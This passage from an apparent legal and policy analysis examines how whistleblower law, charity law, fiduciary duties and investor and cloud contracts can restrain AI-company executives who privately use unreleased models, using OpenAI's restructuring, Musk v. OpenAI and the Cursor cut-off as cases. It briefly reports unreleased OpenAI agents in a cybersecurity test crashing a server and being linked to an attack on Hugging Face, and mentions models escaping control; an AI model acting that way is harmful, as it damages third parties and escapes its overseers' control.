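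No federal statute specifically protects AI employees. Grassley introduced the AI Whistleblower Protection Act in May 2025 with senators from both parties. It would protect current and former employees and contractors who report a substantial and specific danger to public health, public safety or national security to a regulator, to Congress or within the company. According to Whistleblower Network News' *AI Whistleblower Bill Will Bring Transparency and Accountability to the AI Sector*, someone who suffers retaliation could complain to the Labor Department and then sue in federal court for reinstatement, double back pay and damages, and no employment contract could waive these rights.

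In June 2026 Grassley and Senator Chris Coons, a Democrat, proposed nearly the same text as an amendment to the annual defence bill. In late September Grassley tried to pass his bill by unanimous consent, which a single senator can block. It was still pending in November, according to The Legal 500's *Congress Weighs Federal AI Whistleblower Protections For Tech Industry Insiders* (2026). The Legal 500's *The 2026 Midterms And The National Security Outlook* (2026) called the future of the defence bill uncertain. Unpassed bills lapse when the new Congress convenes in January 2027, so without a vote in December the sponsors will have to start again. Both chambers will then have Democratic majorities, but the bill has had support from both parties, so the change need not hurt its chances.

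### One warning, four recipients

Suppose Cara, a researcher at a large California developer, notices that Ben, the executive from the earlier example, and two colleagues are running an unreleased model for Ben's private business. Her protection depends on whom she tells and whether she can point to a breach of law.

| Cara tells | She has reasonable cause to believe they are breaking the law | She thinks the use is lawful but dangerous |
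|---|---|---|
| A regulator | Section 1102.5 protects her job, and section 1833(b) protects confidential disclosure of secrets. At the SEC, Rule 21F-17 and Dodd-Frank also apply if the matter concerns securities. | SB 53, if she is a covered employee and the danger fits "catastrophic risk" |
| Congress | Section 1102.5 probably covers testimony to a committee, and section 1833(b) probably covers secrets she gives it in confidence. | SB 53 on the same conditions, if Congress counts as a "federal authority" |
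| The board | Section 1102.5, since directors have authority over her | SB 53, including its anonymous channel, on the same conditions |
| The press | None of these laws | None of these laws |

Cara may find it hard to name a breach under section 1102.5, which covers violations of statutes, rules and regulations. If the company approved Ben's use, he may have breached only his fiduciary duty, which comes largely from judges' decisions. Her best argument may rest on SB 53, which requires large developers' frameworks to address catastrophic risk from internal use. If the company promised controls on internal use in its framework and the executives bypassed them, any employee can report that the company is not following the framework.

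The protections in the column for lawful dangers would help Cara very little, even if she works on the safety team. SB 53 covers cyberattacks and other crimes only when the model acts without meaningful human oversight, and Ben is directing the model. LawAI notes that a crime a human directs the model to commit falls outside the definition at any scale. Cara could not use this part of the Act to warn that a few people were gathering dangerous power unless the model was helping to make a weapon of mass destruction or escaping control. The federal bill has no such restriction, so it would fit her case far better.

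### How much a warning can do

The case for relying on whistleblowers is that staff can see a capability months before its release. The OpenAI episode suggests that disclosure can change a company's conduct within a week, but the law did little to make that disclosure safe. In September 2026 an Anthropic researcher resigned and wrote on X that AI could "kill us all in a decade", according to WLRN's *With doomsday AI scenarios floated, what regulations are lawmakers pushing?* (2026). He spoke publicly after leaving, so his exit terms mattered more to his legal position than any whistleblower statute.

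Employees who stay can find it hard to prove retaliation. In January 2026 OpenAI fired a senior safety executive a few weeks after she objected to a product launch and raised concerns about child safety. The company said it fired her for discriminating against a male colleague, which she denies. California's reversed burden of proof can help in such a dispute, but only if her objections were a protected report.

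Equity remains a strong reason to keep quiet. Employees of a private company usually can't sell their shares freely, and many depend on sales that the company organises and can exclude them from. Sayidali and colleagues think it is unclear whether a court would treat the loss of equity as retaliation under the federal bill, and propose a sentence that would settle it. They also want Congress to copy Rule 21F-17, because the bill would void a silencing agreement only after someone had defied it, which doesn't help an employee still deciding whether to speak.

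Secrecy further limits who can warn. If only the leadership can use a model, an ordinary researcher may never learn what it is doing. Employees who take classified work to the press risk prosecution, so they have to use official channels. SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity of the federal government.

A warning must also reach someone who can act on it. LawAI finds that California's attorney general has no clear mandate to intervene when nobody has broken a law, and that no federal authority has established jurisdiction over catastrophic AI risks. The Frontier Act, a House bill from July 2026, would let the commerce secretary suspend or restrict a company's AI development in response to an "imminent catastrophic risk". Until some official has such a power, California may receive a protected report of a danger that breaks no law and take no action.

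Automation could weaken this check even if Congress fixes the law. If AI systems replace most of a developer's researchers, as Davidson and his co-authors expect, fewer people will be able to see misuse and object to it, and whistleblower statutes do not protect AI systems that report it.

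## Who controls the company: OpenAI's restructuring and charity law

Ben's use of an unreleased model for his own business is first a matter for his company's directors, who can forbid it, approve it or sue him over it. How well a developer restrains its executives therefore depends on who chooses the directors, what duties those directors have, and who can take them to court. At most companies, only shareholders have these powers. OpenAI began as a charity, so two state attorneys general also had a say, and its 2025 change of legal form is the best evidence so far of what such outsiders can achieve.

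### From charity to public benefit corporation

Sam Altman, Greg Brockman, Elon Musk and others founded OpenAI in 2015 as a Delaware nonprofit, an organisation that has no owners and may not distribute its profits. Its mission was to ensure that artificial general intelligence, which OpenAI defines as AI that outperforms humans at most economically valuable work, benefits all of humanity. Musk gave $38 million. In early 2018 he proposed taking control of OpenAI or folding it into his car company Tesla. The other founders refused, and he left the board that year, according to International Business Times Australia's *Musk-Altman Feud Latest* (2026).

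In 2019 OpenAI created a for-profit subsidiary to raise money from investors. The nonprofit's board controlled the subsidiary, and investors' returns were capped, with the earliest investors limited to 100 times their money. Profit beyond the caps belonged to the nonprofit. A cap that high makes no difference to an ordinary start-up, but it would have mattered if OpenAI's technology had captured a large part of the economy, which is close to the outcome that worries Davidson and his co-authors.

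On 17 November 2023 the board dismissed Altman as chief executive, saying that he had not been consistently candid with it. The board had the legal right to do this without anyone's permission. But more than 700 of about 770 employees threatened to move to Microsoft, the largest investor, and Altman was back within five days. Three of the four directors who had dismissed him left the board.

In 2024 OpenAI proposed converting the subsidiary into a public benefit corporation, a for-profit company whose directors must balance profit against a stated public purpose. The original plan would have ended the nonprofit's oversight of the business. A group of nonprofits, labour leaders and foundations petitioned California's attorney general to protect the charity's assets. OpenAI's *Response to Petition for Attorney General Action* (2025) accused them of "serious misconceptions", but by then the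 company had announced that the nonprofit would stay in control. The Delaware Department of Justice's *AG Jennings completes review of OpenAI recapitalization* (2025) attributes the change to "engagement and prompting" by the attorneys general of Delaware and California.

The deal closed on 28 October 2025. The subsidiary became a public benefit corporation, the nonprofit became the OpenAI Foundation, and the caps on investors' returns were removed. The foundation exchanged its claim to all returns above the caps for ordinary shares. OpenAI put this stake at 26 per cent, compared with 27 per cent for Microsoft, according to Virginia Business' *OpenAI may move forward with new business structure, partnership with Microsoft* (2025). Microsoft also has contractual rights to OpenAI's technology. By September 2026 the foundation's stake was worth close to $200 billion, according to Not For Private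 Gain (2026), a campaign by lawyers and advocates who opposed the restructuring.

### Charity law and its enforcers

When people give property to a charity for a stated purpose, the charity must use it for that purpose. In a charitable trust, trustees hold the property and must follow the terms of the gift. A nonprofit corporation owns its assets outright, but its charter limits what it may do with them. Its directors can't give the assets to themselves or to investors, but they can sell them for a fair price if the charity keeps the proceeds. This is why OpenAI could restructure, and why Delaware hired the investment bank Moelis to help judge whether the foundation was getting a fair deal.

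State attorneys general are responsible for holding charities to their purposes. The beneficiaries of a family trust can sue a trustee who cheats them, but a charity's beneficiaries are the public, and courts don't let a member of the public sue merely because a charity has strayed from its purpose. Delaware's attorney general represents a nonprofit's beneficiaries, who in OpenAI's case are "all of humanity". California's attorney general has primary responsibility for supervising charitable trusts, including out-of-state nonprofits that do business or hold assets there. This includes OpenAI, which is headquartered in San Francisco.

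A few other people can sue in California, including the charity's directors and officers, people with a contractual or property interest in its assets, and anyone the attorney general authorises to sue on the state's behalf. Donors usually cannot sue unless they attached enforceable conditions to their gifts.

An attorney general is an elected politician with many other duties and an interest in local jobs. The California Attorney General's *Memorandum of Understanding* (2025) with OpenAI opens with the thousands of jobs and the billion dollars a year that the company brings to the state. Its first term is that OpenAI will keep its headquarters in California, which helps the state's economy but also keeps the company within reach of the state's courts.

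### What the attorneys general obtained

The attorneys general of California and Delaware agreed not to object to OpenAI's restructuring in return for commitments, but neither formally approved it. California's commitments are in a signed contract that is enforceable in a San Francisco court and ends only if both sides agree. Delaware's were a condition of its "Statement of No Objection". The two sets of commitments largely overlap.

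| Subject | What OpenAI agreed | Where the commitment stops |
|---|---|---|
| Directors | The foundation alone appoints the company's directors, and it can remove them. | It lasts only while the foundation holds special "Class N" shares, which its board may choose to give up. |
| Safety committee | A committee of the foundation's board oversees model development and deployment. It can halt a release even if OpenAI's own risk thresholds allow it. | The foundation must tell California in advance if it materially changes the committee's authority, but it needs no consent. |
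| Safety decisions | The company's directors may consider only the mission, and not shareholders' financial interests. | OpenAI has not publicly explained which decisions count as "safety and security". |
| Separate boards | The safety committee's chair, and within a year one more director, sit only on the foundation's board. | Everyone else may sit on both boards. |
| Notice | The foundation gives California 21 days' written notice before it consents to a change of control, a new mission, a cut in its Class N rights, or a headquarters move out of the state. | Notice is not permission. To stop the change, the attorney general would have to go to court. |

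Both documents describe the foundation's power to appoint directors as "sole", but neither uses that word for its power to remove them, so other shareholders might also be able to remove directors.

The safety committee's powers are the most relevant to a private capability. The committee can halt releases, but that wouldn't stop an executive who keeps a model in-house for his own purposes. To stop him, it would have to rely on its wider authority to oversee "model development" and to require "mitigation measures". It also has what the memorandum calls an "effective approval right" over the company's actions on safety and security, under a contract between the foundation and the company. That contract may well cover internal use, but OpenAI has not published it.

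The short notice period is another weakness. Delaware's review took more than a year, during which OpenAI could not safely complete its deal. If the foundation later decides to give up control, California's attorney general will have 21 days to respond. He can hire experts at the foundation's expense, and the 21 days do not start until the notice is complete. But he would still have to understand the transaction and persuade a judge to block it in far less time than his 2025 review took.

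### Musk v. OpenAI

The attorneys general declined to sue, but Musk, a donor, did. In August 2024 he filed a case in federal court in California against OpenAI, Altman and Brockman, arguing that he had given money on the promise that OpenAI would remain a nonprofit, and that they had broken that promise to enrich themselves. He later added Microsoft as a defendant, accusing it of helping them.

Musk began with 26 claims. Three were derivative claims, meaning that he sued on behalf of the nonprofit and any money recovered would go to it. Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers dismissed these because Musk, who was no longer a director, had no standing. She also refused to halt the restructuring before trial, partly because she thought it "a toss-up" whether a charitable trust had ever existed, according to ChatGPT Is Eating the World's *The Trial of the Century* (2026).

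Press reports differ about how much money Musk wanted because he changed his demand. In January 2026 his lawyers asked for $65.5 billion to $109.4 billion from OpenAI and $13.3 billion to $25.1 billion from Microsoft, or about $79 billion to $134 billion in total. His expert calculated the OpenAI figure by multiplying the for-profit company's value by the nonprofit's share of it, and then by the fraction of that share that the expert attributed to Musk's contributions. The nonprofit was also a defendant, so it would have had to pay Musk from the assets he accused others of taking from it.

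Three weeks before the trial, Musk (2026), in *Plaintiff's Amended Notice of Remedies*, gave up any payment to himself and named no sum. He asked the court to

- hold OpenAI to its founding commitments on safety and open research, under the court's continuing supervision,
- remove Altman from the nonprofit's board, and both Altman and Brockman from their jobs at the for-profit company,
- make the two men hand their equity and other gains to the charity,
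- return everyone else's improper gains to the charity, and
- undo the restructuring.

OpenAI (2026) objected that recovering money for the nonprofit is a derivative claim, which the judge had already said Musk could not bring. It added that in California only a director, a sufficient number of members or the attorney general may ask a court to remove a charity's director. OpenAI had an interest in reading the law this way, but donors do face a real difficulty. Suing for their own benefit takes money from the charity they claim to protect, and they may have no right to sue on the charity's behalf.

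The judge never had to resolve this, because the case ended after the liability phase. She had left remedies for a second phase, according to Daily Journal's *Musk's case against OpenAI to proceed in bifurcated trial*. The jury considered two claims against OpenAI and its founders, breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment. On 18 May 2026, after a three-week trial in Oakland, the nine jurors deliberated for less than two hours and found unanimously that Musk had sued too late on both.

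The time limit was three years for breach of charitable trust and two for unjust enrichment, according to FindLaw. Counting back from August 2024 gives cut-off dates of August 2021 and August 2022. Musk said he learned that OpenAI was no longer operating as a nonprofit only in 2022, when he heard that Microsoft was about to invest $10 billion. OpenAI had announced its for-profit subsidiary in 2019, and the jurors found that any harm to Musk came before the cut-off dates.

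The jury was advisory, so the judge could have rejected its finding. She adopted it the same day, saying there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for it (Michigan Public, 2026).

No court has decided whether OpenAI's leaders betrayed its charitable purpose. The jurors in Musk's lawsuit never reached that allegation, according to Daily Journal's *Jurors never reached Musk's allegations that OpenAI abandoned nonprofit mission* (2026). They also didn't consider whether Microsoft had helped in a breach, or OpenAI's defence that Musk had behaved improperly by trying to hire its staff for a rival, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring*. Musk complained on X that he had lost on a "calendar technicality", in a post quoted by CBS News' *Jury unanimously dismisses Elon Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. He was right that the finding concerned only timing, but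 the verdict doesn't support his further claim that there was "no question" about the theft.

Musk said he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit. His antitrust claims could still go to a second trial, but Swift (2026) thought the testimony had made them harder to prove, because it led the judge to conclude that the AI industry is highly competitive.

Musk's defeat does not prevent an attorney general from suing. California gives its attorney general ten years to sue over a breach of charitable trust, compared with the three years Musk had. In the memorandum, the attorney general promised not to object to the 2025 restructuring, provided that the information OpenAI had given him was accurate and complete, and he reserved all his other rights.

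### What directors and executives owe the company

Outside charity law, the main restraint on a company's leaders is their fiduciary duty to act with care and loyalty for the company and its owners. OpenAI and Anthropic are both Delaware corporations, so Delaware's courts set the standard. The courts rarely punish a careless decision if the directors made it honestly, and most company charters rule out damages for carelessness. The courts are much stricter about breaches of loyalty.

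Ben's conduct resembles that of Charles Guth, president of the sweet manufacturer Loft in the 1930s. Guth acquired the Pepsi-Cola business for himself and built it up with Loft's money, staff and factories. In *Guth v. Loft* (1939), Delaware's Supreme Court made him hand his Pepsi shares to Loft. The case established the corporate opportunity doctrine, under which a director or officer may not take a business opportunity for himself if the company could afford it, it falls within the company's line of business, the company has an interest or reasonable expectation in it, and taking it would put his interests in conflict with his duty to the company.

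If Ben uses the unreleased model to build a rival AI product, this test fits him well. If he uses it to design medicines, he can argue that the company was never going to enter that business. But he would still have used the company's model and computing power for private profit, and a court could order him to give up that profit even if the company lost nothing.

Civil courts can thus take far more from a disloyal executive than the criminal court took from Ding, whose sentence depended largely on Google's losses. The deterrent is still weak, because an executive who only has to hand back the gain can never expect to lose more than he stood to gain, even if he is certain to be caught. Deterrence therefore depends on additional penalties, such as damages, legal costs or the loss of his job.

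Ben can also get permission lawfully. If he tells the board everything and its disinterested directors approve in good faith, his use of the model is usually safe from challenge. Delaware also lets a company give up its claim to specified kinds of opportunity in advance. Since March 2025 it has been easier for a controlling shareholder to deal with his own company. For most transactions, approval by a committee of disinterested directors or by a vote of disinterested shareholders is enough. These rules are useful because founders and investors often have several businesses, and companies sometimes benefit from dealing with them, but they leave the decision to directors who may owe their seats to the founder. Some companies have avoided Delaware's rules by reincorporating in Nevada or Texas.

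Suppose instead that the board never learned about Ben. Directors have a duty of oversight, known as the *Caremark* duty after a 1996 case about a healthcare company whose illegal payments to doctors had cost it about $250 million. Directors breach it if they make no good-faith effort to set up a system for reporting problems, or have one and consciously ignore its warnings. The judge in that case called such a claim "possibly the most difficult theory in corporation law" for a plaintiff. The plaintiff must show that the directors acted in bad faith, not just that they did their job badly.

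Plaintiffs do sometimes survive a motion to dismiss. In 2015, listeria in Blue Bell ice cream killed three people. The company's board had no committee or regular procedure for food safety, and in 2019 Delaware's Supreme Court let a shareholder's suit against the directors go ahead. The case settled for $60 million in 2020.

*Caremark* claims usually concern breaches of the law, so a lawful but dangerous use of a model would rarely support one. SB 53 may have changed this a little, since a large developer that ignores its own safety framework now breaks the law. A board that never asked whether the company was following its framework would resemble Blue Bell's board.

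The right to sue over all this belongs to the company, so the board decides whether to use it. A shareholder can bring a derivative suit on the company's behalf, but must first ask the board to act or show that at least half the directors could not consider the request impartially. Members of the public can't sue. At OpenAI, the foundation's directors also owe duties to the mission and the public, so an attorney general could sue them if they knowingly let an executive use the company's models for his own purposes.

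### Public benefit duties and Anthropic's trust

The duties of a public benefit corporation protect outsiders less than the name suggests. Under Delaware law, its directors must balance the shareholders' financial interests, the interests of people materially affected by the company's conduct, and the public benefit named in its charter. Courts will accept almost any informed and disinterested decision as a proper balance. OpenAI made a much stricter commitment, to consider only its mission in safety decisions, because the attorneys general insisted on it.

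Only shareholders can sue to enforce the balancing duty, and in a private company they must together hold at least 2 per cent of the shares. At OpenAI's valuation of $852 billion, that is about $17 billion. In a listed company, shares worth $2 million are enough. A stock-market listing would therefore let far more people sue to defend OpenAI's mission, though critics often see a listing as a threat to it.

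Anthropic has been a public benefit corporation since its founding in 2021. It was never a charity, so no attorney general has the kind of power over it that California's has over OpenAI. Its main safeguard is the Long-Term Benefit Trust, whose trustees have no financial stake in the company and choose their own successors. The trust holds a special class of shares that lets it elect and remove some of the directors, and the number it could elect was to grow to a majority of the board. Its appointments include Jay Kreps, the chief executive of the software company Confluent, in 2024 and Reed Hastings, a co-founder of Netflix, in 2025.

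Trustees who can replace most of the board can also replace the chief executive through the directors they choose. But according to Anthropic's 2023 account, a large enough supermajority of shareholders can change the trust and its powers without the trustees' consent. The required majority rises as the trust's powers grow, though the account gave no percentages. Anthropic said it included this override because the arrangement is an experiment and might go wrong. The override also means the trust cannot protect the mission from shareholders who are nearly united against it, and they are most likely to unite when the trustees' decisions threaten to cost them a lot of money.

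The OpenAI foundation would lose control of the company if the foundation's board gave up the Class N shares. Not For Private Gain reports that OpenAI may go public in 2027 or sooner, and has asked OpenAI to confirm that the foundation would keep its powers. If OpenAI went public, it would have to answer in its prospectus, because American securities rules require a company selling shares to the public to describe the voting rights of each class.

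### How the checks have performed

OpenAI's retreat from its first plan is the best evidence that these structures can restrain a developer. The company wanted to end the nonprofit's control, and two state officials could have sued to stop it. Investors had tied part of a $40 billion funding round to the restructuring, so OpenAI had good reason to settle. Delaware's Senator Coons welcomed an agreement that "ensures a non-profit focusing on Americans' best interests remains in control" (Office of Senator Chris Coons, *Senator Coons statement on Delaware agreement with OpenAI*, 2025). In its *Statement on OpenAI's Restructuring* (2025), Not For Private Gain, which opposed the restructuring, called the result "inherently contrary" to the charitable mission but a "substantial improvement" on the original proposal.

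The safety committee has also used its powers. Its chair, Zico Kolter, testified at Musk's trial that it had twice formally asked for a model to be delayed, that its questions had delayed other models, and that nobody had pushed back. The public doesn't know when or why it made the requests.

Robert Weissman of the advocacy group Public Citizen thinks the foundation's control is "illusory" because there is no evidence that it has ever imposed its values on the company (The Philadelphia Inquirer, 2025). Given Kolter's testimony, that claim is too strong, but Weissman is right to doubt the foundation's independence. In September 2026 every director of the foundation except Kolter also sat on the company's board, so the directors were mostly supervising themselves. OpenAI had until late October to name a second director who would serve only the foundation. The two directors it had added in July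 sat on both boards, and both run companies that are significant OpenAI customers. Not For Private Gain found no sign that the foundation employs anyone to help the part-time committee oversee the company.

The attack on Hugging Face in July 2026 was the first serious test of the new arrangement. In late June OpenAI's staff linked suspicious activity to a cybersecurity test but advised that stopping the test "was not required". In early July the agents crashed an internal server. OpenAI patched it and resumed such tests on 7 July, days before the attack. Outsiders don't know whether anyone told the safety committee about these events before the attack. OpenAI has since said the committee will oversee its investigation. The committee's best-defined power is to halt a release, which would not have helped because the models responsible were unreleased.

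The 2025 terms also do little about the pressure that defeated OpenAI's board in 2023. The foundation can replace the company's directors, who can dismiss the chief executive, but employees can still threaten to leave and investors can withhold money. If AI systems take over most of the research, a walkout would do less damage, and a board could more easily dismiss a chief executive whom the staff support. A chief executive could also more easily ignore staff who object to how he uses the models. The board would then have to find out for itself what he was doing, so the safety committee's lack of its own staff would matter more.

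## Cloud and investor contracts: Microsoft's rights over OpenAI and the Cursor cut-off

Investors and cloud companies, like directors, can restrain a developer's executives. Most frontier developers need more money and computing power than they have, so the companies and investors that supply them can attach conditions, and can act on them even when nobody has broken a law. Microsoft's agreement with OpenAI is the most useful example because, for a time, it settled who had rights to a model that OpenAI kept for its own use.

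### Microsoft's rights before and after April 2026

Microsoft has put more than $13 billion into OpenAI since 2019. In return it received an exclusive licence to OpenAI's technology and a share of its revenue. Microsoft's cloud service, Azure, was also the only way for other companies to connect their software to OpenAI's models. Microsoft stood to lose much of this once OpenAI reached artificial general intelligence (AGI), and OpenAI alone could decide when that had happened. Fortune (2025) wrote that Microsoft was reportedly worried that OpenAI would declare AGI prematurely.

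Microsoft and OpenAI changed their agreement on 28 October 2025, when OpenAI restructured, and again on 27 April 2026. They published matching accounts of the first changes (OpenAI, 2025; Microsoft, 2025) and of the second (OpenAI, 2026; Microsoft, 2026).

| Subject | October 2025 | April 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Models and products | Microsoft has a licence through 2032, which is exclusive until AGI and continues after it. | The licence still runs through 2032 but is no longer exclusive. |
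| Research (the confidential methods for developing models) | Microsoft has rights until AGI or through 2030, whichever ends first. | The companies did not say. |
| Cloud | Other companies' software reaches OpenAI's models only through Azure until AGI, except for US national security customers. | Products normally launch first on Azure, but OpenAI may sell them on any cloud. |
| Revenue share | OpenAI pays Microsoft a share until AGI. | OpenAI pays the same share through 2030, up to a total cap. Microsoft stops paying a share to OpenAI. |
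| Who decides that OpenAI has reached AGI | OpenAI declares it, and an independent expert panel must verify it. | The question no longer seems to affect Microsoft's rights. |

The expert panel's role was short-lived. On 27 February 2026 the companies said that the definition of AGI and the process for recognising it had not changed. Two months later they announced that OpenAI's payments would continue "independent of OpenAI's technology progress". Willison (2026) and Directions on Microsoft (2026) both took this to mean that the AGI clause no longer applied.

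Microsoft had also lost some of its control over OpenAI's computing. Early in 2026 Amazon said it planned to invest $50 billion in OpenAI, which would use Amazon's chips for some of its work. Microsoft hinted that it might dispute the deal but never sued, and in April it gave up its exclusivity.

### What the terms meant for a hidden model

The October 2025 terms let Microsoft use OpenAI research that included "models intended for internal deployment or research only". Ben is the executive who runs his employer's unreleased model for his private business. If his employer had signed the same contract, its investor would have had rights to that model, whether or not the company ever meant to sell it.

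Those rights would have lapsed once the panel verified AGI, although Microsoft's rights to released models ran through 2032. On a plain reading, OpenAI could then have kept its strongest model from Microsoft by not releasing it. This would have been hard to do in secret, because OpenAI would first have had to show the panel of outside experts what it had built. Under the older terms, OpenAI could have ended Microsoft's rights by declaring AGI itself.

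The April 2026 announcements mention only models and products, so it is unclear whether Microsoft's research rights survive. If they survive unchanged, Microsoft may have a claim on OpenAI's internal models until 2030. If they have lapsed, the licence may not cover a model that only OpenAI's staff use. This is the most important open question about the agreement for anyone worried about a private capability.

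The other terms would have done little to stop Ben. Azure's exclusivity applied to sales, and he isn't selling the model. The revenue share applied to the developer's income, and his business's profits go to him, not the developer. Microsoft would have had to know about the model to claim it, and neither company has described a right to inspect OpenAI's unreleased work. As a supplier of computing, Microsoft might notice a very large training run, but since October 2025 OpenAI has been able to buy computing elsewhere without giving Microsoft the first chance to provide it.

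### What investors can block and see

Investors in private companies usually negotiate two kinds of protection. A veto, or consent right, requires the company to get their approval before taking certain steps, such as selling itself or issuing shares that rank above theirs. Information rights entitle them to regular accounts and budgets, and sometimes to visit the company and ask questions. Standard American information rights let the company withhold trade secrets, and end when it lists on a stock exchange.

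A veto can be a powerful private form of advance approval. OpenAI could not restructure in 2025 without Microsoft's consent, and it stood to lose as much as $10 billion in funding if it missed a year-end deadline, according to *OpenAI has an AGI problem*. Microsoft used its position to obtain the expert panel, longer rights to OpenAI's technology and permission to pursue AGI without OpenAI. These terms made OpenAI's technology a little less private, since a second company would have it too. But Microsoft was bargaining for itself, and the attorneys general had to obtain the safety commitments separately.

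Vetoes of this kind cover changes to the company's structure, so Ben would need investors' consent to sell the company, but probably not to run one of its models overnight.

Anthropic's investors have less say. Amazon has no voting rights, no board seat and no observer at board meetings, according to Mint's *Why Anthropic could owe Amazon $110 b*. Google's shares don't carry votes either. The seven founders jointly hold one share with 50.1 per cent of the votes on most matters, and any four of them can decide how to cast those votes. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1* (an S-1 is what a company files before selling shares to the public), thezvi reads the terms as allowing the founders and employees together to overrule the Long-Term Benefit Trust.

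Large investors can still attach conditions to their money. Google can tie $30 billion of its funding for Anthropic to revenue targets, according to Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic IPO exhibits show 9% interest on Broadcom's $42bn chip notes*. Amazon has agreed to lend or invest up to $15 billion more in instalments of $5 billion, each conditional on Anthropic reaching a certain computing capacity. Both conditions concern Anthropic's growth, not who may use its unreleased models.

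### Cloud companies and the power to switch off

A cloud company can stop a developer from running a model by cutting off its computing power, without going to court. Standard cloud terms let the provider suspend a customer immediately if, for example, the customer's activity threatens other people's security or could make the provider legally liable. A developer that spends billions may negotiate different terms.

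Some of the largest computing contracts can be cancelled at short notice. Anthropic pays SpaceX $1.25 billion a month for computing under a deal running to May 2029, but either side can cancel on 90 days' notice, according to capefearadvisors, in *Anthropic, Adding It Up*. Reflection AI, a smaller developer, pays SpaceX $150 million a month and has the same right to cancel after the first three months, according to TechBriefly (2026). SpaceX also owns xAI, so both developers rent from a competitor that can end the contract without giving a reason. If the length of tasks AI can handle doubles every four months, the rate METR gives, it would grow by about two-thirds during a 90-day notice period.

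Anthropic's other cloud contracts give it much less freedom. It must spend at least $110 billion with Amazon by April 2036 or pay the difference, and it can cancel only if Amazon materially breaches the contract. It has committed another $114.5 billion to Google and $44.9 billion to Microsoft, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic grows more reliant on Google, Amazon, Microsoft* (2026). A developer with four big suppliers can probably survive losing one of them, and each supplier would risk a lot of revenue by cutting it off.

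A cloud company also knows little about what its customers do. It can measure how many machines they use, but standard terms restrict it from looking at their data. Audits are mostly done by customers checking the provider's security. Ben's use of the model would look like his company's other work. If the provider did find out, suspending service would punish the whole company for what one executive had done.

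Developers that sell access to their own models can see more, because they process every request. Most have acceptable-use terms that list what customers may not do, and reserve the right to suspend anyone who breaks them. According to Mint's *Anthropic’s IPO prospectus by the head-spinning numbers*, Anthropic estimates that 5 to 7 per cent of its 2026 revenue came from customers who were breaking its terms, probably including rival developers that trained their models on Claude's answers. On the $33 billion it took in the first nine months of the year, that would be roughly $1.7 billion to $2.3 billion. Big customers may also refuse the terms, as the Pentagon did in its dispute with Anthropic over military use of Claude (Fortune, 2026).

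Suspending access works only if the seller runs the model itself. OpenAI's *Our agreement with the Department of War* describes a contract under which the Pentagon can use models only through the cloud, with safety systems that OpenAI operates, and cannot install the models on its own devices. Microsoft is in a much stronger position because its licence covers the weights of OpenAI's released models, so OpenAI could not simply cut it off as it could Cursor.

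### The Cursor cut-off

Cursor is a code editor that lets programmers choose among AI models from several developers. OpenAI had supplied it with models for nearly four years when SpaceX bought it for $60 billion, in a deal that closed on 14 August 2026. Two weeks later, OpenAI told SpaceX that it would end the contract.

OpenAI cut off Cursor under a change-of-control clause, a term that lets one party cancel when the other gets a new owner. According to OpenAI's *Our decision on Cursor following its acquisition by SpaceX* (2026), the clause had to be used within a limited time after SpaceX bought Cursor. OpenAI gave the longest notice the contract allowed and proposed 12 November as the shutoff date. Until then Cursor could keep its existing models but would not get new ones, such as Astra, which OpenAI was about to release.

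OpenAI said that it could not be confident SpaceX would follow its terms. It said that Twitter had broken its contract with OpenAI after Musk bought it, and that Musk had admitted under oath that xAI had violated OpenAI's terms of service. SpaceX now owns both Twitter and xAI. OpenAI did not accuse Cursor of a breach and did not need to, because Cursor indisputably had a new owner. Cancelling under the acceptable-use terms might have required OpenAI to prove that Cursor had broken them.

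OpenAI also had a commercial reason to withdraw. IDC's *OpenAI's Cursor Withdrawal Heats Up the Battle for Agentic Coding* (2026) argued that withdrawing would strengthen Codex, OpenAI's own coding tool. Programmers could still have bought access from OpenAI directly and used it inside Cursor, so the cut-off would not have been complete.

On 12 November OpenAI extended Cursor's access without setting a new cut-off date, according to Clubic's *OpenAI fait volte-face*. On 2 December it announced a new agreement with SpaceX, which had just renamed the editor Grok Build. Constantin (2026), in *OpenAI reverses Cursor cutoff and keeps its models in SpaceX’s Grok Build*, reports that the editor now offers the whole GPT-6 family, including Astra.

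OpenAI said the agreement includes stronger protections on the use of its models and their outputs, but did not describe them. The companies kept the financial terms secret, according to Reuters' *OpenAI reverses plan to cut SpaceX-owned Grok Build access to its models* (2026). TechCrunch, as cited by Clubic, guessed that OpenAI agreed because it wanted more revenue before listing its shares, and that SpaceX agreed because it hoped to rent computing power to OpenAI.

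The clause gave OpenAI leverage. It kept Astra out of Cursor's own menu for about three months and led SpaceX, or at least its lawyers, to negotiate. Whether it made misuse less likely depends on protections that nobody outside the two companies has seen.

Change-of-control clauses matter most to someone who uses money from a private capability to buy companies. Each company he buys may lose suppliers that distrust him, as Cursor nearly did. The clauses don't constrain an insider who gains power within a company he already runs, because contracts usually define a change of control as a merger or a sale of most of the votes or assets.

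### What the other party would settle for

In general, only the parties to a contract can enforce it. California's attorney general can enforce OpenAI's 2025 commitments because he signed them. When Microsoft and OpenAI changed the AGI clause in April 2026, nobody else had a right to object, even though the clause had been the only contractual test of whether OpenAI had reached AGI, and that test involved outside experts.

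The usual remedy for breach of contract is enough money to put the injured party where it would have been if the other side had kept its promise. Judges order a party to carry out a contract only when money would be inadequate, although they are more willing to forbid the misuse of confidential technology. Many commercial contracts also cap damages, often at a year's fees. A developer that expects to gain more than it would owe can therefore break the contract and pay the damages.

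An injured party may also agree to take a share of the gain. Suppose Ben diverts $1 billion of his employer's business to his own company, and one investor in the employer has a 20 per cent revenue share and 27 per cent of the stock, as Microsoft had at OpenAI in October 2025. Ignoring costs, the investor loses $200 million in revenue share and up to $216 million from its 27 per cent stake in the remaining $800 million. Ben could pay the investor $416 million and still keep $584 million. The investor would then have no financial reason to object, though the other shareholders could still sue him.

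An investor or supplier will fairly reliably oppose an insider who takes business away from the company, provided it finds out and he doesn't buy it off. It is much less likely to oppose a founder who uses a private capability to make the company itself dominant, because it would profit too. For example, Amazon's stake in Anthropic was worth about $135 billion to $150 billion at the share prices proposed in November, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New IPO Filing Shows Amazon, Google Will Own Over A Quarter*. Anthropic must also spend $110 billion on Amazon's cloud.

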